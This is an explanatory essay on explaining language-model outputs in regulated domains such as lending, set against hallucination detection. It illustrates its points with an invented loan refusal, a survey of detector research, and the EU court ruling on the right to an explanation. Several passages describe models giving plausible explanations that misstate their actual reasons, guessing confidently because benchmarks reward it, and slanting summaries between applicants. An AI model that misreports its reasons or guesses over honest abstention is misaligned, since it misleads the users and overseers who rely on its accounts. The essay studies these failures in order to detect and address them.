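# Explaining the outputs of language models: what is needed beyond hallucination detection, and how explanations serve users in regulated domains

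## What there is to explain in a language model's answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or documents, it returns an answer in ordinary prose, and organisations now use language models on material such as clinical notes and loan files. An explanation of an answer is an account of why the model gave it, meant for someone who will use that account. Explainable AI, the field that tries to provide such explanations, is several decades older than today's language models.

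Most software that helps people judge a model's answer looks for hallucination, meaning output that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by its sources. This is sensible, but it covers only part of what people want to know, and perhaps the smaller part for someone whose loan or benefit depends on the answer.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. In the notation of Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, the input tokens are $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and the output so far is $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$. The next token is then a draw from

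$$p(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_k,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Language models choose tokens by a random draw, called sampling, so the same input can lead to different answers. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

The model's input is the prompt, which usually holds an instruction, the user's question and any documents the user supplies. Many organisations also use a retrieval system, which picks passages from a collection, such as a company's rulebook, and adds them to the prompt before the model starts. Everything else the model uses comes from training. Developers adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts a vast body of text well, and then adjust them further in response to human ratings of its answers. The parameters do not record what the model learned from each text.

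A model can also write about its reasons, either before or after it answers. A chain of thought is reasoning text that comes before the final answer, while a self-explanation usually comes after it. Sun (2026) formalizes the difference in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. With a chain of thought, the model reads the input $x$, draws the reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, and then draws the answer $\hat{y}$ from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$, so the answer can depend on the reasoning. When the explanation $z$ comes after the answer, the model draws it from $p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$, so $z$ cannot affect the answer.

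### A refusal in which every fact is true

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks real corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. The software first extracts rules from the policy's 90 paragraphs, and the final set contains 36 rules. It then gives a language model one rule and one application at a time, and the model returns a verdict with a justification.

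The following case is invented and much simpler. Ms Novak, a self-employed caterer, asks a lender for a loan. The lender caps total debt payments, including those on the new loan, at 40% of net income. For self-employed people, it counts average income over two years. A language model reads the file and writes a summary: Ms Novak earned an average of €2,400 a month over the past twelve months, pays €700 a month on existing debts, would pay another €350 a month on the new loan, and paid one credit-card bill late. The model recommends refusal. When the loan officer asks why, it answers that payments would take 44% of her income.

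A hallucination checker compares each of these statements with the file, and all of them pass. The income matches the bank statements, the debts match the credit report, the late payment happened, and €1,050 is 44% of €2,400. This check leaves five questions unanswered: what the answer is based on, why the model gave it, what would change it, whether it is correct under the applicable rule, and how confident the model is.

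The summary does not show what the recommendation is based on. The model may have used the income figures, a passage of the policy that the retrieval system fetched, or a link between catering and unpaid loans that it learned in training.

The reason a model states for its answer may not be what caused the answer. The model may cite the 40% cap given in the prompt when the late payment was the deciding factor. One way to check is to delete the late payment from the file, run the model again and see whether it still recommends refusal.

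Based on the stated reason, Ms Novak would have to cut her monthly payments by €90, to €960 (40 per cent of €2,400), to change the answer. This holds only if the model really applies the ratio it cites.

The refusal is wrong under the lender's own rule. Ms Novak earned €3,200 a month in the year before last, which makes her two-year average €2,800, and €1,050 is 37.5% of that. The model used a true figure for the wrong period. A checker that recomputed the ratio from the policy would catch the mistake, but it would be testing compliance rather than facts. In 11 real applications at Erste Bank, the prototype correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions (departures from policy that the bank allows but must document). In one of the two misses, the model again invented nothing. Voboril reports that the new loan lacked the required covenants (contractual conditions on the borrower), but the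 application listed covenants from an earlier loan and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. The prototype's false alarm rate is harder to judge because Voboril and a bank expert examined only selected findings.

Last, the word "refuse" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 97% or 55%. At 55%, the lender might get eleven refusals and nine approvals if it ran the prompt twenty times. Semantic entropy, a detection method, measures this kind of spread. Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that information about a model's uncertainty is not really an explanation, but it can help someone argue against a decision.

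### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution means assigning credit for an output to parts of the prompt, to source documents or to training data. In Ms Novak's case, it might credit "refuse" mostly to the line about the late payment. A common form gives each input token $x_i$ a score $a_i$ for its estimated importance. Researchers obtain the scores by deleting or masking tokens and measuring how the output changes, or by related methods such as Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of tokens. Sun notes that scoring tokens singly can miss effects that arise only from pairs. For example, "self-employed" and "twelve months" are each unremarkable in a loan file, but together they show that something went wrong.

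*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. If the late payment tipped the recommendation, the model's explanation about 44% is unfaithful but very plausible, since it cites a real policy and gets the arithmetic right. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

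Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Even if people make better decisions with an explanation, that does not show it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Every test of faithfulness is also a proxy, because there is no observable record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Sun finds that improvement on one such test does not reliably carry over to others. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which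 model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

Language models widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness because they produce plausible explanations so easily. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to training on huge amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, which leads models to produce text that resembles good human reasoning. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further and denies that self-explanations are explanations at all. Asking a model for its reasons starts another run of next-token prediction, which on Sarkar's account has no access to the process behind the first answer. This is a strong argument against relying on reasons given after the answer, which may match the real cause but are not guaranteed to. Sarkar extends the argument to cases where the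 user asks for the answer and reasons together, which seems too sweeping. A chain of thought is part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can be a cause of that answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it was one in a particular case.

Researchers who study hallucination often use "faithful" for output that agrees with the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many people confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. The summary of Ms Novak's file is faithful in the first sense.

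Counterfactual simulatability offers a way to test an explanation without opening the model. The test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's output on a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced it for free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect a yes for pork belly too, and GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was factually correct and still gave a wrong picture of the model. Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its precision,

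$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x') = o_{x'}\,],$$

where $C^*$ is the set of changed inputs on which the explanation lets a reader infer an answer, $h(x')$ is the reader's inference and $o_{x'}$ is what the model actually outputs. For Ms Novak, a loan officer who has read about the 44% would predict approval if the new loan cost €250 a month, since payments would then be just under the cap. If the model refuses that application as well, the explanation has misled the officer.

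A predictor might guess correctly without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests the predictor with and without the explanation and counts only the difference as the explanation's effect. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human. An explanation can be faithful without helping a person predict what the model will do. For example, a printout of the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader.

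### Recourse, contestation and reliance

Ms Novak can respond to the refusal by seeking recourse or by contesting it, and each requires different information. Recourse is what a refused person can change to get a different decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, limit it to inputs a person can act on, such as income, and exclude those like age or marital status. Her recourse is to save €90 a month by borrowing less or paying off a card. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong or unlawful. She would contest it by pointing to the two-year average and asking the lender to recalculate.

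Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which presumes that the decision is correct, from contestation, which presumes that it is mistaken. An accurate statement of what would change the outcome can therefore do harm. If the lender tells Ms Novak only about the €90, she may scale back her business plans in response to a refusal that the policy never supported. Huang and Grote add that the facts useful for recourse are rarely the ones useful for contestation. People seeking recourse need to know about features they can alter. People challenging a decision as discriminatory need to know whether the result would have been different had they been of another race or sex, which they cannot readily alter, so a single "what if" statement is unlikely to serve both purposes.

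Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence that is enough to overturn it, and they require only the first for contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender, by its own principles, to overturn a decision. The first is wrong data about the person, and using a one-year income where a two-year income belongs comes close to that. The second is neglected evidence that would have overturned the result. The third is disagreement among equally well-supported models. Eleven refusals and nine approvals in repeated draws from one model somewhat resemble this third kind, although Freiesleben and colleagues mean disagreement between separate models.

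Appropriate reliance means that the user accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The loan officer who signs Ms Novak's refusal over-relies on the model. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object to judging reliance by outcomes, because trusting the model can then count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in another that looks identical to the user. They would call reliance appropriate when the user had reason to expect the model to do better than the user would. By that standard, an officer with a heavy caseload might be excused for trusting a model with a good record. Much then depends on whether the explanation made checking feasible, and a line such as "income averaged over twelve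 months; policy requires twenty-four" would have done so.

### One answer or the whole model

All of these terms concern a single output. Researchers call an account of one output a local explanation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe it formally as a simple function $g$ that approximates the model $f$ in the neighbourhood of one input $x$. For Ms Novak, $g$ would reproduce the model's recommendation on her file and on files very like it, and could fail badly for a salaried applicant. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it computes an output, often aims at mechanisms that hold across many inputs. (Usage varies; Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same word.)

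Whether a lender should use the model at all is a separate matter, which Huang and Grote call justification. Experts have to establish it from the model's record over the whole population of applicants. Even if a lender shows that its model agrees with experienced staff on 95% of files, Ms Novak's could be among the other 5%. Local explanations also have limits. One might suggest, for example, that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a clash with common sense establishes only that the model errs somewhere near this applicant, so the decision itself may still be correct.

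### Who uses an explanation

Four audiences have a stake in the refusal. Ms Novak is the affected person. She did not use the system herself, like a patient whose doctor uses a model for clinical notes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes such patients as indirect stakeholders. Ms Novak uses an explanation to decide whether to adapt, contest the refusal or go elsewhere. The loan officer is the professional user and has to accept or overrule the recommendation, perhaps within minutes. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to serve or decide about people, often without having built it. It wants to know whether the system works well enough to keep and where it goes wrong. A financial supervisor checks whether the lender has met its legal duties, which may include giving reasons.

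Different audiences need different things from an explanation. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a deployer may look for signs that the system can inform staff decisions and cut costs, while affected people may want to learn whether it discriminates. Regulators and auditors often ask for rigorous documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. One response is to write several explanations of the same decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trains a small language model on US mortgage data to produce one version for experts and a plainer one for consumers. Tuning the tone made the consumer version more readable and polite without changing the decision. This makes the explanation more plausible, but doesn't show whether either version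 faithfully describes how the decision was made.

In practice, explanations have tended to serve affected people least. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that local explanations were used mainly by engineers and data scientists to audit models before release. The interviews predate today's language models, so they are better evidence of where the methods came from than of current practice.

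### From rules and tables to open-ended text

Explanations were once nearly a by-product of how a system worked. In the early 1970s MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks learn from data and contain no such rules, so by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. As public concern about bias in credit and criminal sentencing grew in the 2010s, so did demand for methods that could explain a model from the outside. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017.

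These methods suit a small credit model. Each applicant is a row in a table with perhaps twenty columns, and the output is one number. An additive method splits that number into a baseline and a contribution from each column, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, so a lender can read off how many points a late payment took off the score. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examines whether a language model can put such contributions into words, and whether it can rank the columns without being given the contributions. The content of the explanation comes from the credit model only in the first task.

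Open-ended text removes most of what made this workable. A loan file has no fixed columns, and Ms Novak's income may appear in it three times, so deleting one mention shows little about its effect. Deleting all three leaves a document unlike any real application, and the model's response to it may not help explain its response to the original. The output is a paragraph, so someone has to decide whether "refuse" and "approve only with a guarantor" count as the same answer. The models are also far larger, and many are proprietary, which, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, makes methods that need access to the model's internals nearly impossible to use. Unlike a credit scorecard, a language model will also generate a fluent explanation of its own answer on request.

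## Hallucination detectors: what they measure and what they leave unexplained

A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a single risk score. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal detector as a function $G(Q,A)$ that equals 0 when the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ agrees in meaning with a truthful response, and 1 otherwise. Real detectors approximate this function, and researchers usually grade them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

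Detectors differ in the evidence they use. Some compare several answers to the same question, some use the model's internal activity, and some look for documents that support each claim.

### Sampling several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find confabulations, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with random sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

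The software first puts the question to the model several times, ten in their main tests. A language model then compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Finally, the software computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over these groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x),$$

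where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to the question $x$ has the meaning $c$. Farquhar and colleagues estimate it by adding up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group. If a company does not release those probabilities, they use each group's share of the answers, which works about as well.

Suppose that seven of ten answers agree, two others share a different meaning and one stands alone. The entropy is then

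$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that treats every rewording as a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models that had them made too few mistakes to study. A lender's model has the applicant's file, so these results may not carry over to it. Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, the method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers about when a television service launched, and so flagged a correct answer.

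A more serious weakness is that the formula cannot detect an error the model makes every time. If the model averages Ms Novak's income over twelve months in all ten runs, it returns 44% each time and the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct figure that never varied. Farquhar says in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that if a model makes consistent mistakes, "this new method won't catch that".

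In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions and separated those that a model repeated in all fifteen further samples from those that varied. They tested four models with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones, and so looked more reliable. Part of this drop results from the study's design, since the researchers selected the repeated errors for their consistency.

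Their figures on model size are more worrying, because larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend holds, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes. A second model helps somewhat, because models seldom share these mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model would presumably help less if both models relied on the same outdated rulebook.

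### Probes on internal activations

Between reading a token and producing the next one, a language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell true text from false using these numbers. In its simplest form it computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the activations at token $i$, training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe needs no repeated answers and can run while the model is still writing.

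Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each name, date and citation on the web. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. On medical questions not used in training, the figures were 0.91 and 0.60.

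This probe caught about 70% of the invented items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider that too unreliable for high-stakes use. The labels are imperfect too. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 729 of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probe also misses false relations between real things, such as a sentence that credits a real judge with another judge's ruling, because there is no invented name to flag.

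Probes also perform worse on repeated errors, though the drop is smaller than for semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues found that probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors in every comparison.

Some of the highest published scores come from easier conditions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an average AUROC of 0.954 over three models and three datasets, one of questions that invite common misconceptions and two of dialogues. Their probes worked on prewritten true and false answers, which the model only had to read. Most of the signal lay in the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues applied that difference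 to answers a model had written itself, and the AUROC fell to 0.477, which is no better than chance. They do not present their method as a detector for freely written text, and a buyer should not take the 0.954 as a forecast of its performance on such text.

### Checking claims against sources

Claim checkers use outside evidence and are the closest to what a human fact-checker does. Systems such as FActScore and SAFE, which Obeso and colleagues describe, split an answer into small claims, search for evidence on each and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. *Explainable Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2025, describes similar pipelines that label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One common score is simply

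$$\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}.$$

One of the eleven rival methods tested in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this share to measure faithfulness to the evidence.

A claim checker can catch a consistent error if the evidence contradicts it. Checking takes time and money, since one sentence may yield tens of claims and each may need several searches. The search may also miss the relevant document, and the judging model may misread it. A supporting passage shows that a claim is defensible, but not whether the model used that passage.

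On the share of supported claims, Ms Novak's summary gets a perfect score.

### How the detectors compare

*OpenHalDet* runs the same tests on 16 detectors, using 17 datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. No type of detector performs best in every setting. The table shows some of Li and colleagues' AUROC results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Task | Best detector | Its AUROC | Semantic entropy |
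|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Probe | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | Probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | Probe | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Program code | Comparison of activations across samples | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Calls to software tools | Probe | 0.93 | 0.60 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the trained probes perform, because most of the probes were trained on other examples from the same dataset. Semantic entropy used five samples instead of ten, which may explain part of its poor results. *BEACON* (2026) also reports a low score for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, 0.595 when used alone, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other signals.

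Changing the model can affect a detector's performance as much as changing the task. PRISM, the probe that did best on retrieved passages in the table, dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 when the answers came from Qwen3-8B. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models. Those were summaries of news articles, so the results are only indirect evidence about loan files or clinical notes, but they give a deployer little reason to trust detectors on summarization, which may be the task office staff most want to hand over. A lender would have to test a detector on its own model and files.

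### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to the way developers train and grade models. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that

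$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or erroneous ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject must write falsehoods about it, even if its training text contained none. Birthdays are an example, since they follow no pattern and each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

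Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p > 0$. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, a guess earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

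Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show this incentive in a test of four commercial models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who ranks systems by accuracy would therefore reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty they tried.

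This account of why developers have tolerated guessing is convincing, but it concerns hallucination in general, so users cannot learn from it why a model gave a particular answer.

### What a perfect detector would leave open

The output of an ideal detector $G$ would, by definition, depend only on the question, the answer and the truth. Two models that give the same answer to a question for different reasons would therefore get the same score.

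A model can give a true answer for a bad reason. Suppose a benefits office asks a model whether a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit. The model correctly answers yes, but it would have answered no if the claimant had had a different surname. $G$ returns 0 because the answer is correct. When the next claimant whose surname has the same effect has savings below the limit and the model again answers yes, $G$ will flag the mistake. Its output will not link the two cases, so the office will correct one file without learning that surnames affect the model's answers in others.

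Recommendations are harder to fit into this scheme because "refuse" is neither true nor false. Where a written policy settles the outcome, the office can treat the required decision as the truth and compare the model's output with it. Much of lending, medicine and social work leaves room for judgement, and those cases have no such reference. Sampling can still help somewhat. If twenty runs give eleven refusals and nine approvals, the entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two outcomes. A loan officer could learn from this that the recommendation is close to a coin toss, but not which part of the file made it so uncertain.

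Hallucination detectors miss omissions because they check what the answer contains. A hospital discharge letter may list every drug and dose correctly but leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. The share of supported claims is then 100%, and a model can raise its share by leaving out whatever is hard to support. Sometimes it should do so, and Kalai and colleagues want graders to give credit to answers that omit dubious details. To tell a prudent omission from a harmful one, someone has to specify what the answer needed to include. In Ms Novak's case, it needed to include her income in the year before last.

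Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing outputs. Two applicants might have files that are identical except for their names. The model's summary of one file mentions a late payment, and its summary of the other mentions ten years of punctual rent. Both files contain both facts, so every sentence is true and $G$ passes both summaries. An auditor would have to compare the summaries, or change the name in one file and run the model again.

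Li and colleagues exclude refusals to answer when they score detectors, which is reasonable for their purpose. But if a chatbot declined to explain the appeals procedure to some claimants, the results would not show it.

### Explanation methods as diagnostic tools

Some researchers use explanation methods to find out how hallucinations arise. *Explainable Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) divides this work into internal methods, which trace an output to input words or parts of the network, and post-hoc methods, which check or revise the output with outside help. The second group includes retrieval and fact-checking, although the survey acknowledges that these were not designed for interpreting models. The survey's definition of explainability also excludes the provenance of inputs, which it assigns to data governance. This omission is odd from a user's point of view,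 since someone who doubts an answer may well want to know which document it came from.

Hallucination detectors vary widely in how much they explain to a user. A fact-checking pipeline that displays the claim, the passage and the verdict gives a loan officer something to verify. It shows why the claim lacks support, but not why the model made it. The probes of Obeso and colleagues mark suspected errors in the text. In one legal text, the probe highlighted a fabricated detail, "at his residence in San Diego". A lawyer would know what to look up, but would learn nothing about how the model came to produce the phrase.

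Lee and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations towards the average for false answers made the model less truthful, and removing that component made it more truthful. This suggests that the difference they measured helps to cause the errors. However, its direction was almost unrelated from one dataset to the next, so even an engineer could not treat it as a general sign of falsehood, and it would be of no use to a patient.

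The risk score does not identify the cause of an error either. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary guesses from misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and object to calling them all hallucinations. The distinction matters because a deployer might fix a guess by supplying a document, while a failure of reasoning could persist even with the right document in the prompt.

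### Whether a reliable warning is enough

Many users may only want to know when to double-check an answer, and a reliable warning would be enough for that, even without reasons. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate that clinics could readily use. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing the questions with the highest entropy made the remaining answers more accurate. The case for warnings is strong when users can look up the facts themselves. A nurse who learns that a dose is doubtful can check it in the drug reference without needing to know why the model got it wrong.

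The detectors available so far are a long way from that reliable warning. Suppose that a set of medical answers contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 100 are invented. At the setting described above, the best probe of Obeso and colleagues would catch about 70 of the 100 and also flag 90 of the 900 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. When they used such probes to make a model abstain, a meaningful cut in hallucinations cost about half of the correct answers. (How people respond to warnings of this quality is a separate matter.)

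Better detectors would resolve that objection, but they would help Ms Novak little, because her refusal contains no false statement to flag. Even if a detector did flag the 44%, she would learn only that something might be wrong with the figure, not that the model had used the wrong period.

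## Laws, court rulings and supervisory rules: what must be explained, and to whom

In the European Union, Ms Novak may be legally entitled to more than a warning that the 44% could be wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The regulation does not specify how much information is enough, but the EU's highest court ruled on that question in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract.

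### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's credit and had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed CK no more information than she already had.

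CK had a score and a statement that the company had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the score was produced. The company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, nevertheless found that the company had met its obligation, so CK sued again.

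The score showed CK as a very good credit risk, although the real assessment had lost her a €10 contract. The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard the new case, saw clear signs that the company's information was factually wrong. It appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company would have to disclose.

The expert's list suits a scorecard, a model that converts each fact about a person into points and adds them up. The judgment does not give the company's formula, but a typical scorecard has the form

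$$s = \sum_j w_j\,v_j(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is a fact such as age or address, $v_j$ converts it into a value, and $w_j$ is its weight. The expert wanted CK to receive her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which everyone gets the same value (all ages from 26 to 35, say). "Equal weighting" reveals only that the $w_j$ are equal. Suppose CK had scored 90 on three factors and 10 on her address. Her average would be 70, and nothing in that number or in the equal weights would point to the address.

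The company could still have disclosed a formula it did not use. So that CK could check whether it had, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after. That list would have given her information about other people.

### What the company had to explain

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. People subject to an automated decision may ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people use these rights, which they cannot fully do unless they understand the decision's reasons.

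The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The person has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", but it is not binding. A company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Nor does the complexity of the system excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real profile differed from the one CK had received, the company also had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

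The words "actually applied" are important for language models because they make faithfulness part of the legal duty, so a convincing account of some other procedure would not satisfy it. A company that uses a scorecard can give an explanation that is both faithful and brief. In the invented example above, it could tell CK that her address lowered her score by 20 points compared with her other factors.

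Ms Novak's lender could truthfully describe the procedure around its model: which documents went into the prompt, which policy the model had to apply, and who reviewed the result. But if it passed on the model's statement about the 44%, it might be describing principles that the model had not applied. The case did not involve a language model, but the Court's remark about complexity makes an exemption for language models unlikely.

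The counterfactual is probably the easiest part of the ruling for such a lender to use, since it can delete the late payment and run the file again. Because the model samples its answers, though, the result might be that refusals fall from eleven runs in twenty to four. An accurate explanation would then be about odds, which is harder to put in plain language. (Whether such statements hold up when applicants act on them is a question for audits.)

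A counterfactual about Ms Novak's payments would not show her that the model had averaged her income over the wrong period. Her separate GDPR right to access her personal data might help her more, because the Court treats that access as the way to check that the data are correct. If the record read "€2,400, twelve-month average", anyone who also had the lender's policy could see the error.

### Trade secrets

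Under the Court's ruling, trade secrecy can limit what CK is told but does not defeat the right to an explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law precludes such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

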